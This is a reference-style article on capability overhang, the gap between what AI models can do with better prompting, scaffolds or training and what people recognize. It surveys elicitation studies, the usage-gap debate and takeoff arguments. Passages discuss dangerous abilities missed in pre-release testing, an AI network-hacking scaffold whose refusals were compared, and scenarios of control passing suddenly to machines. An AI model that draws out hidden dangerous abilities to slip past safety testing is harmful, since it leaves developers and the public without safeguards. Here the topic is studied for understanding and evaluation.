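# Capability overhang: AI abilities that exist before anyone draws them out or notices them

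## What capability overhang means, and how it differs from hardware and compute overhang

A capability overhang is the gap between what a trained AI model could do if people drew more out of it and what people currently recognize it can do. The term comes up mostly in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train such a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because they do not program its abilities one by one, they have to test the model to find out what it can do. Testers look only for abilities they have thought of, using the prompts and software available to them, so a model can have abilities that its developer has never seen.

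Researchers disagree about how large the gap usually is. Some think it is large and that existing models' abilities emerge in sudden jumps. Others think developers close most of it quickly. The gap's size matters for safety because a developer who misses a dangerous ability in testing may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

The phrase reached a wide audience through Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by the researcher Jason Wei, including arithmetic, word unscrambling, college medicine and Swahili proverbs. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models are very bad at it and models past some size are suddenly much better. Clark pointed out that researchers knew of these cases only because somebody had built a benchmark (a standard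 set of test questions) and run models on it. Nobody could say what other abilities the models had that no benchmark tested. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think" and that the techniques for exploring them were "very juvenile".

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than Clark drew. A list of surprises is a good reason to expect more, but it doesn't show how many remain or how much they matter. Emergence is also a difference between small and large models, whereas an overhang involves a single model under different treatment.

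Clark was more specific the following March, in the week OpenAI announced GPT-4. He wrote in *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023) that the model had a capability overhang because several things had changed at once: it scored much higher on hard benchmarks, accepted images as well as text, and could take in much longer documents. He thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities, or therefore the full range of possible misuse. He called the applications of the day "the comparatively dumb ones" and expected users to discover the rest over the following months and years.

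### Elicitation and a definition

Elicitation means drawing more performance from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Prompting, which takes the fewest resources, means changing the text that goes into the model, for instance by adding a few solved examples or a request to work step by step. A person can also run the model many times on the same task and keep one of the answers, chosen by majority vote or after a check. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

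A scaffold can make a surprising difference to an AI's performance. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, described ARTEMIS, a scaffold that researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built to find weaknesses in computer networks. A supervising agent assigns work to any number of sub-agents, each with instructions for its task, and a separate module sorts the findings. The researchers tested it on a real university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside ten human professionals, and in Clark's reading it performed at their level. Three existing scaffolds found nothing. Clark likened a scaffold to a management structure, and he took the result as a sign that current systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". However, the AI refused the task under two of the three failing scaffolds, so part of the contrast comes from refusals, which don't measure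 skill.

There is no agreed formula for the overhang. The one that follows is this reference's own formalization. Fix a task, a trained model, and a budget B of money, labor and time. Let S(m) be the score the model reaches with elicitation method m, and let R be the score that people now recognize. Then:

overhang(B) = (the highest S(m) among all methods m that cost no more than B) − R

Nobody can observe that highest score directly, because nobody has tried all the methods. Testers can instead measure the elicitation gap, which is a model's score with strong elicitation minus its score with ordinary elicitation. If people judge the model by its ordinary score, and the strong method fits the budget, the elicitation gap is a lower bound on the overhang.

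R also depends on who recognizes the ability. It may be that nobody has drawn the ability out, which was Clark's worry in 2022. Or someone may have demonstrated it without most people noticing. For example, a researcher might publish a new scaffold while the developer's customers, and perhaps its regulators, keep quoting the old score. An ability can move from the first condition to the second. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, gives an example in a Wall Street Journal column excerpted in Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*. People using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, found a way of running it that produced finished, bug-free programs without human intervention. The ability, which nobody had known about, was then hidden only from people who hadn't heard of the discovery.

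The formula does not count abilities that people know about but seldom use, because R already includes them. The proper name for this is the usage gap, the difference between what models are known to do and what most people and firms use them for.

The size of the overhang can depend entirely on the budget. Suppose a model solves a certain programming task on 2% of its attempts, and each attempt costs a dollar. A hundred dollars buys a hundred attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If people recognize only the 2% success rate, the overhang is zero at a budget of one dollar and about 85 percentage points at a budget of a hundred.

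Those 85 points are useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Picking one of the hundred at random brings the chance of success back down to 2%. A majority vote also fails unless the wrong answers vary so much that the right one, which appears about twice in a hundred attempts, is still the most common. If the task comes with a complete set of automatic tests, checking costs almost nothing. If an engineer has to read each attempt for ten minutes, checking all hundred takes nearly 17 hours, and the labor costs far more than the hundred dollars. If a checker accepts every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones, an accepted program is correct only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) of the time, or about 29%.

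The calculation also assumes a single task with a steady 2% success rate. An average of 2% across many tasks could mean that the model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case trying again would not help.

Another reason to set a budget is that enough fine-tuning or reinforcement learning adds new abilities to a model rather than drawing out existing ones. Without a spending limit, any model's "overhang" would include almost everything that further training could achieve. The exact limit is a judgment call, but a sum that is small compared with the cost of the original training seems reasonable, and many elicitation methods cost much less than that.

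### Counting elicitation in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. "Compute" here means the amount of calculation that goes into training. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an elicitation method, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the method, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if a model took 10^24 operations to train, and matching its improved score without the method would take 5 × 10^24, the gain is 5.

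Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases in which a small model with some method beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests. Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but took about ten times as much compute to run. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and letting a second, trained model choose among them had a gain of more than 26, but took about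 200 times as much compute to run.

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares would come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, and Davidson and colleagues saw this as a problem for anyone trying to control what a released model can do.

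These figures describe models of the GPT-3 generation and the years just after it, so they are not a guide to current systems. The gains are also narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow human instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Five times the training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a method with a gain of 5 may improve it at one thing. The gains of several methods also can't simply be multiplied together. As of 2023, it was not known how much the methods deliver in combination, or whether their gains shrink or grow as models get larger.

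### Hardware overhang and compute overhang

Well before 2022, AI forecasters used the word "overhang" for a different worry. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described a scenario in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write. When someone finally writes it, there could be a "computing overhang", a large amount of cheap computing power available to run it. People could copy the AI onto many machines until AIs outnumbered humans, and the copies might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave this as one of two reasons to think control could pass from humans to machines quite suddenly. The other was that an AI might improve its own design.

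AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time the software for them is invented. Many powerful systems would then be running almost as soon as the first one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI starts out rare.

The idea belonged to a larger argument about "takeoff", the speed at which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the case for a fast takeoff in his book *Superintelligence*. He defined the rate of improvement as the effort going into making a system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. An overhang makes the system easier to improve. Besides hardware, he considered a content overhang, in which an AI able to read quickly could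 absorb the contents of the internet in a short time. Readers in an online discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, were not persuaded. One asked why a human-level AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on the way to becoming human-level. The same objection applied to chips, since people will have bought extra hardware before the decisive moment if it is cheap and helpful.

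That objection has held up well. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet when the models were still weak, and they buy about as many chips as they can get. Part of the older idea still holds, though. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the same chips can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

"Compute overhang" is a worse term, because people use it to mean different things. Some mean that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. That claim is nearly empty, because the amount of hardware needed depends on the software, and with good enough methods very little might be enough. Others mean that researchers may be one or two insights away from building such an AI with far less compute than today's largest training runs use. Still others mean how much a human-level AI could improve its own software.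 In the simplest and most useful sense, which the table uses, there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger. This depends on how much compute a leading developer could gather for one run, and only indirectly on the total number of chips in the world.

| | What lies idle | What releases it | What the jump looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
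| Hardware overhang | Chips that already exist and are busy with other work | The invention of software for powerful AI | Many copies of a powerful system appear almost at once |
| Compute overhang | Room for much larger training runs | A decision to spend more, or the end of whatever held spending back | A new and stronger model, once a large training run has finished |
| Capability overhang | Ability in a model that already exists | A better prompt, scaffold or fine-tuning method | The existing model improves for everyone who has the method, with no large training run |

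As the middle columns show, a pause in AI training would affect each overhang differently. A capability overhang is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because an observer can count chips and estimate the size of training runs from spending and electricity use, but has no way to count the prompts that nobody has discovered yet.

The three are not fully independent. The methods with the largest gains in the 2023 survey often multiplied the cost of running the model by ten, or by a hundred or more. People with spare chips can therefore use elicitation methods that others can't afford, so cheap hardware increases B in the definition above. A tester with a thousand dollars may miss dangerous capabilities that a company with a data center could elicit.

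### The usage gap takes over the name

In January 2026 OpenAI began using "capability overhang" to mean a usage gap. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A few days later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's program for governments, defined it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between the people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, if nobody used AI well, there would be no overhang by Osborne's definition, but a very large one by the definition in *AI for self empowerment*.

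The report's main figure compares subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, by how many reasoning tokens they used. These are the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers, and the report calls the total "thinking capabilities". A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Wealth did not fully explain the pattern, since Vietnam and Pakistan ranked near the top for tools that carry out tasks for the user. Even among active users of the Enterprise plan, which companies pay for, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

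OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy that does not capture the true ceiling of the tools, which seems right and may even be too generous. A ratio between two groups of users doesn't measure what the model could do for either group. Someone with easy questions needs few reasoning tokens and may be getting everything he wants. The Enterprise figures are better evidence, because a person who has never opened a tool cannot have judged it useless from experience. OpenAI also has a financial interest in its recommendation, because it sells the remedy.

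Mollick (2026) made a more vivid case for the usage gap in September. In *The Overhang*, he argued that the models then available were enough to transform large parts of the economy even if nothing better followed. He had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for a film trailer for his new book. Without clear instructions, it built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program. It also wrote a script, generated voices and music, and delivered the film 45 minutes later. Mollick writes about AI for a living but had not known that the model could operate Blender, so the ability was hidden from him, in the older sense of the term, whether or not OpenAI knew about it.

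Mollick acknowledges that he chose the projects, saw where the AI had gone wrong, and asked for second versions. He thinks users with expertise and taste get much more out of the same model. If so, the user's skill is part of the budget in the formal definition, and the overhang is larger for an expert than for a beginner with the same subscription. However, he picked the examples himself, and by his own account they are flawed. They show that the models can do striking things for a well-placed user, but they don't show how much of the economy consists of similar work.

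In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) had already offered a less flattering explanation of why people use so little of what AI can do. OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" seemed to him a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that people plainly want. ChatGPT had between 800 and 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He argued that if people can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, a better model may not help them. They may not know what to ask, or a chatbot may be the wrong kind of product for their work.

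Evans and Mollick could both be right, since a model can be very capable and still come in a form that suits few people. They disagree about how to close the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI proposes access and training, and Mollick thinks users need to bring more of their own knowledge to the tools. Evans expects the solution to be new products, which someone other than OpenAI may well invent. How much people use models tells us little about whether the models have abilities that nobody has drawn out. Customers could use few of a model's abilities even if its developer knew them all, and the model could still surprise its developer even if customers used it fully.

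## The case for a large hidden gap and sudden jumps

In his September 2025 post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that companies create an overhang by moving to the next model before they understand the current one. Competition pushes researchers to build a new model instead of studying the one they have. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people have since found in it, and Alfour expects the same of later models. He thinks the overhang would be much smaller if companies started on a new model only once they were confident they had got everything out of the old one.

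His main point is that the gap is "there and consistently under-estimated", because people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist. He doesn't claim that the gap is growing in every respect. Money and talent flow into larger models, which widens it, but people also find the easiest improvements early, which narrows it. He thinks even an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brings massive returns.

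A critic asked Alfour to name a useful task that current models could do with better elicitation. Alfour listed methods, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, but named no task. He said that in three years people will know far more about how to use today's models, just as they now know more about the models of three years ago. Someone who can't think of an example has therefore learned very little, unless they have searched hard for one.

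That reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the gap is. The next discoveries might add only a few points to a test score, or they might turn a chatbot into a competent engineer. People who share Alfour's worry may be slow to produce better evidence because, as he points out, a technique that strengthens an old model would probably strengthen the newest one too, so looking for hidden ability also speeds up AI development.

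### Why nobody knows the upper limit

Others who expect a large gap make the bolder argument that nobody can put an upper bound on what today's models could do. Suppose someone claims that a strong team could use the best current models to automate 95% of the tasks in AI research, given four years and a tenth of the compute originally used to train them. Most people who worry about AI would probably call this false, but disproving it would require trying a great many elicitation methods on one model, which almost nobody does any more.

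Researchers did learn to get the most out of some older systems. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each occupied thousands of researchers for years. A leading company now replaces its base model after a little under a year, and its flagship version after a few months. The tasks also change, with developers mostly wanting good chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and agents that write software by 2025. By the time people have learned to use a model well for one kind of work, they have a better model and want it for something else.

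This can happen even if every company behaves sensibly. A company will skip an elicitation project that would return three times its cost if the same engineers could return five times their cost by training a new model. Similarly, chip manufacturers turned to processors with several cores only after shrinking the transistors had stopped making single cores much faster. On this view, unused ways of improving existing models accumulate for as long as training new ones is more profitable.

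The argument explains how a large gap could persist, but the lack of an upper bound is not evidence that the gap is large. It is equally compatible with a small gap that nobody has measured. The example also assumes a generous budget. A tenth of the original training compute is more than ten times what fine-tuning typically took in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. Much of the ability that emerged after four years might therefore be new.

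### From a large gap to a sudden jump

A large gap doesn't have to close suddenly. Suppose better elicitation could raise a model's score by 30 points. If people discover ten tricks over two years and each adds three points, progress will look smooth. If a single trick adds all 30, the score will jump. The case for jumps therefore needs more than a large gap. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Ability builds up during training without anyone seeing it.
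2. One technique unlocks that ability across many kinds of task.
3. The technique is cheap and spreads fast.
4. It works on models that companies have already released.

The argument depends most on step 2, because if every kind of task needs its own technique, people will release the hidden ability piece by piece, however much of it there is. Most methods in the 2023 survey helped with only a narrow range of tasks, but there are broader techniques. The main example is the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

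Few people dispute a weak form of step 1, because users keep finding abilities that developers missed. Whether step 3 holds depends on the method. A new prompt can reach millions of people in a day for free, but a method that makes a model a hundred times as expensive to run helps only those who can pay.

Step 4 determines who gets the new ability. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can apply a new technique to it, and the developer can't take the model back. If the technique works only as part of a new training run, the improvement arrives with the next model, and outsiders can't easily tell it apart from ordinary progress.

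### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models have great raw ability but are "hobbled" in obvious ways. For example, people had been asking language models to answer hard mathematics problems immediately, and a person would also do badly under that constraint. Letting the model write out its steps removed it. He called such improvements "unhobbling" and guessed that they mattered about as much as larger training runs or more efficient training methods.

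GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, but between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a scaffold for programming. On a set of tasks for AI agents from the evaluation organization METR, GPT-4's base model completed 5%, the version that OpenAI first released completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and scaffolds completed nearly 40%. These results are good evidence that a single base model can support very different levels of performance, but weaker evidence for sudden jumps, since the gains came in stages and from several improvements together.

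Aschenbrenner thought the largest remaining handicap was time to think. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would be doing the equivalent of several months' work. To estimate the effect, he used a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more compute during play could replace ten times more compute in training. If language models followed the same pattern, 10,000 times more thinking would improve them about as much as a thousand times more training, which is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suspected that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to use the extra thinking.

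That forecast was right about the direction, as companies began releasing reasoning models later that year. The exchange rate is much less reliable. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can check whether extra thinking helped, but most professional work can't be checked this way.

Aschenbrenner also expected the economic effects to come abruptly, in what he called a "sonic boom". To use a limited model, a firm has to redesign its workflows and build software around it, which takes a long time. An AI that could join the company like a remote employee, read its documents and use its ordinary programs would need much less of this work. If such an AI arrives before firms have finished adapting to earlier models, they may skip the intermediate models and adopt it directly. The economic value of AI would then jump, even if the models had improved steadily.

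Most of that jump would come from closing the usage gap, because firms would be adopting abilities that people already knew about. The jump depends on the AI being as easy to adopt as Aschenbrenner imagined. New employees need access to files, someone to check their work, and someone to take the blame when it goes wrong. If AI workers need the same, firms will adopt them at different speeds and the boom will be more gradual.

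### Experiments with prompts and scaffolds

Aschenbrenner's figures describe models that are now old. Two experiments from June 2026 tested much newer ones.

In one experiment, a small research team gave an AI agent the task of learning a judge's taste in poetry. The agent and the judge both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model, which wrote the poems, and the judge scored them according to preferences the agent could not see. The agent was limited to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores. It had to work out from them what the judge liked, then submit the prompt it expected to produce the best poems. The team repeated this with five different judges.

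The researchers split performance into efficiency and persistence, which they called propensity. Efficiency is how much the agent improves for each score it buys, and persistence is how much of the budget it uses before it stops. The distinction is useful because an agent can fail by learning little from its attempts or by giving up early, and only the first looks like a lack of skill. The agents tended to give up early, and with a larger budget they bought more scores in total but left a larger share unspent.

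One intervention added a short note to the prompt, saying that the task was learnable, that some prompt would earn a nearly perfect score, and that an average score of about 4 was far from the best possible. The note made the agent more efficient without making it buy more scores. It also worked on a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a budget of 1,000, that model's score on the team's normalized scale roughly tripled, from 0.133 to 0.412.

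The best scaffolds worked by clearing the agent's memory. In the "handoff" method, the software shut down an agent each time it submitted its answer and started a new one in the same workspace, with the earlier results and a summary from its predecessor. Another method compressed the agent's working record every 40,000 tokens. Both led agents to work longer. They also helped on smaller budgets, which agents nearly used up even without these methods, because the agents reasoned more about each score they received. Handoffs and the improved prompt together roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

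Demanding more effort worked badly. When the software responded to each submission by telling the agent to work harder, the agent usually replied that it had run out of ideas. That happened in 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, with more than half of the budget still unused on average. Another scaffold rejected any final answer until the agent had used 95% of its budget, and agents wasted scores on prompts they had already tested. A long instruction to really try had no useful effect, and neither did having a manager agent divide the budget among sub-agents.

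The doubling shows that a competent team can still find large improvements in a recent model with little effort. But part of the gain came from the most effective sentence, which gave the agent a hint that real users could not honestly give. The researchers knew that a nearly perfect prompt existed, whereas a scientist with an open problem usually doesn't know whether a solution is within reach. All the tests used one artificial kind of task, and the team offered them as proof that such gains are possible, not that they are typical.

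The other experiment covered more models and a wider range of questions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. He published his predictions before collecting the data. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second assigns planning, acting and checking to separate roles, and the third writes a complete plan before carrying it out.

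The choice of scaffold mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions. Excluding runs that failed because of a software fault, it answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. The gap is 14 points in the main analysis, which counts those runs as wrong answers. Starace likens the 28-point gap to an earlier one of about 30 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a programming benchmark.

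| Model | Gap on harder questions, main analysis | Gap without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The true figure for Opus may well lie between 14 and 28. The fault occurred when a tool for fetching web pages returned an error, and it mostly affected Claude models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures understates how well the scaffolds perform, but dropping them could overstate it, because questions that depend on troublesome web pages may be harder than average. The smallest gaps in the table are also somewhat suspect. Each is the difference between the best and worst of three noisy scores, and because that difference can't be negative, chance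 alone would produce some gap.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Once the faulty runs are excluded, this held among the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of all. If that pattern is general, elicitation will still matter as models improve, because people will keep giving them harder work.

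The results give less support to the idea that one technique draws out ability in every model. The three-role scaffold clearly beat ReAct for Claude models on the harder questions, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Gemini did best with the scaffold that plans everything in advance, answering 86% of the harder questions at the lowest cost per correct answer of any combination. The same scaffold hid some of Haiku's ability on the easier questions, where it scored about 23%, roughly 23 points below its best result.

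Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length may already do much of what a separate planner does, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. For example, it had no text editor and reached the web in a different way. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the procedure and the tools. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 were never completed.

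Cybersecurity is another example, though rival agents' refusals make the comparison less clear. Some versions of ARTEMIS, the hacking scaffold Clark described, cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for the kind of human professional whose performance it matched.

### Whose ability a scaffold shows

A skeptic can accept all of these scores and still deny that they reveal anything hidden in the model. The extra intelligence may come from the person who designed the scaffold. In the extreme case, almost any model will get a perfect score if the prompt contains the answer. Milder cases are common, where people do much of the thinking themselves by writing long, detailed instructions for a single task.

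Putting the same scaffold around a weaker model can separate the designer's contribution from the model's. If the designer supplied most of the intelligence, the weaker model should do nearly as well. In Starace's experiment with the plan-first scaffold, GPT-5.5 answered about 85% of the easier questions and Haiku about 23%. The scaffold helped only models that could write a good plan and follow it, so most of the ability came from the model.

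How much the designer knew about the task also matters. Starace used the same general procedures for all the questions, so the procedures could hardly have contained the answers. The handoff method in the poetry experiment was general too, but the note about a nearly perfect prompt gave the agent information specific to that task. ARTEMIS falls in between, because its designers built it for hacking but it writes the instructions for its own sub-agents as it runs.

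The objection weakens the case for sudden jumps more than the case for a large gap. An expert's labor counts as part of the effort of elicitation, and a reusable scaffold has to be designed only once. But if each new kind of work needs an expert to design another scaffold, hidden ability will emerge only as fast as experts can build them. The manager design that failed at poetry resembles the one that succeeded at hacking, which suggests that scaffolds often need to be fitted to the task. A sudden jump across many fields would need a technique that works without such fitting.

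## The case for a small gap and steady progress

The most detailed reply to Alfour's post took the opposite view. Its author guessed that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now train their models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which should draw out most of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task used in training and with similar computation per answer.

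In the reply, the author conceded that models may still be under-elicited on messy work with goals that are hard to check. To put an upper bound on that gap, the author suggested taking a model's performance on the kinds of task it trained on and assuming that better elicitation could bring its messy work up to the same level. Spending as much on computation as a human worker earns, or far more, might also improve performance. The author guessed that this could be like having the models of 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher and rather impractical price.

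Part of the reasoning was that GPT-5 was already fairly expensive to run at its highest reasoning setting, which seemed to leave little room for improvement. Alfour objected that a reasonable way to spend money on computation needn't be close to the best way. He was right, but the reply also made a better argument, that extra computation brings only modest returns with existing methods, though this doesn't cover methods nobody has found.

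Running a shop is an example of messy work. When Anthropic let Claude try it, Claude did poorly, and Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding, such as careful prompts and easier business tools. Companies have put far more effort into scaffolding for programming agents because they make money from them. But shopkeeping may also be harder for a language model than programming, in which case better scaffolding would close only part of the gap in performance.

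### How reinforcement learning makes an occasional success reliable

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the two correct attempts slightly more likely and the text of the other six slightly less likely. On the next round, perhaps three attempts in eight succeed. After many rounds on thousands of problems, the model may usually solve on its first try problems it used to solve one time in four.

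GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method for training reasoning models, works roughly this way. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score, and there is no success to reinforce. When the model's success rate on a problem is 2%, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 15%. That chance falls below 1% if the success rate is 0.1%. The method therefore works best on tasks a model can already do occasionally, which is why many researchers think of it as elicitation.

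### Whether the training reveals ability or creates it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

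Lucky guesses explain little of this. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training even seemed to narrow what a model could do. In one run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

These results can also support the case for a large gap. With each of six training methods, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. However, getting those extra points in practice requires a checker that picks out the correct attempt.

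*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) improved base models without further training or a checker. Its method chooses complete answers approximately in proportion to p(x)^4, where p(x) is the probability that the model writes answer x. This favors answers that were already likely. Lowering the "temperature", a more familiar technique, favors likely tokens one at a time, which can give very different results. Suppose a model writes one solution 40% of the time and three others 20% of the time each, and those three share a first step. Applying the fourth power to each step separately leads to the shared first step about 84% of the time, because 0.6^4 is about five times 0.4^4. Applying it to complete answers picks the 40% solution about 84% of the time, because 0.4^4 is about five times 3 × 0.2^4.

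Calculating this exactly would mean considering every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation based on an algorithm from 1953. The software picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model.

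| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone produces about three quarters of the method's gain in mathematics, so much of the apparent hidden ability comes from a poor default setting. The programming result is also less impressive than it looks because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

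A follow-up, *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), trained a model to get the benefits of such sampling in a single generation. Before this training, sampling sixteen candidate answers raised the model's score by 12.4 points. Training alone provided 11.6 of those points, and using the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more. This fits the small-gap view well, since a trick adds little once developers have trained its benefits into the model.

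*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, approached the question by limiting how many parameters training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 200 bytes, or about two lines of text. That is too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been in the pretrained model already.

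Some of the gains from such small changes may be trivial, though. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly improved the format of a model's answers. It also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But another 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even with lenient scoring, which suggests some real improvement in reasoning.

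The main objection to Yue and colleagues' finding is that it may reflect the limits of one training recipe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes those limits to the lack of a training signal on problems where every attempt fails. It argues that a curriculum, which controls which problems a model trains on and when, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. A model that has learned to solve moderately hard problems reliably may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position in between. It studied the base model behind one reasoning model and concluded that, on hard competition problems, training contributes a few decisions that the base model would not make.

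Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, adds ability by their measure. The distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each had. Their experiments used fairly small models, and they thought that much larger training runs, or practice on tasks with many steps, might change their result for reinforcement learning.

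Whether training reveals an ability or creates one depends on how many attempts the base model gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's capabilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could never solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, that standard is almost impossible to meet, because a model that picks its words at random will eventually write nearly anything. A solution that the base model finds once in ten attempts is a hidden ability, but if it finds the solution only once in a billion attempts, training that makes the solution reliable has, for practical purposes, created a new ability.

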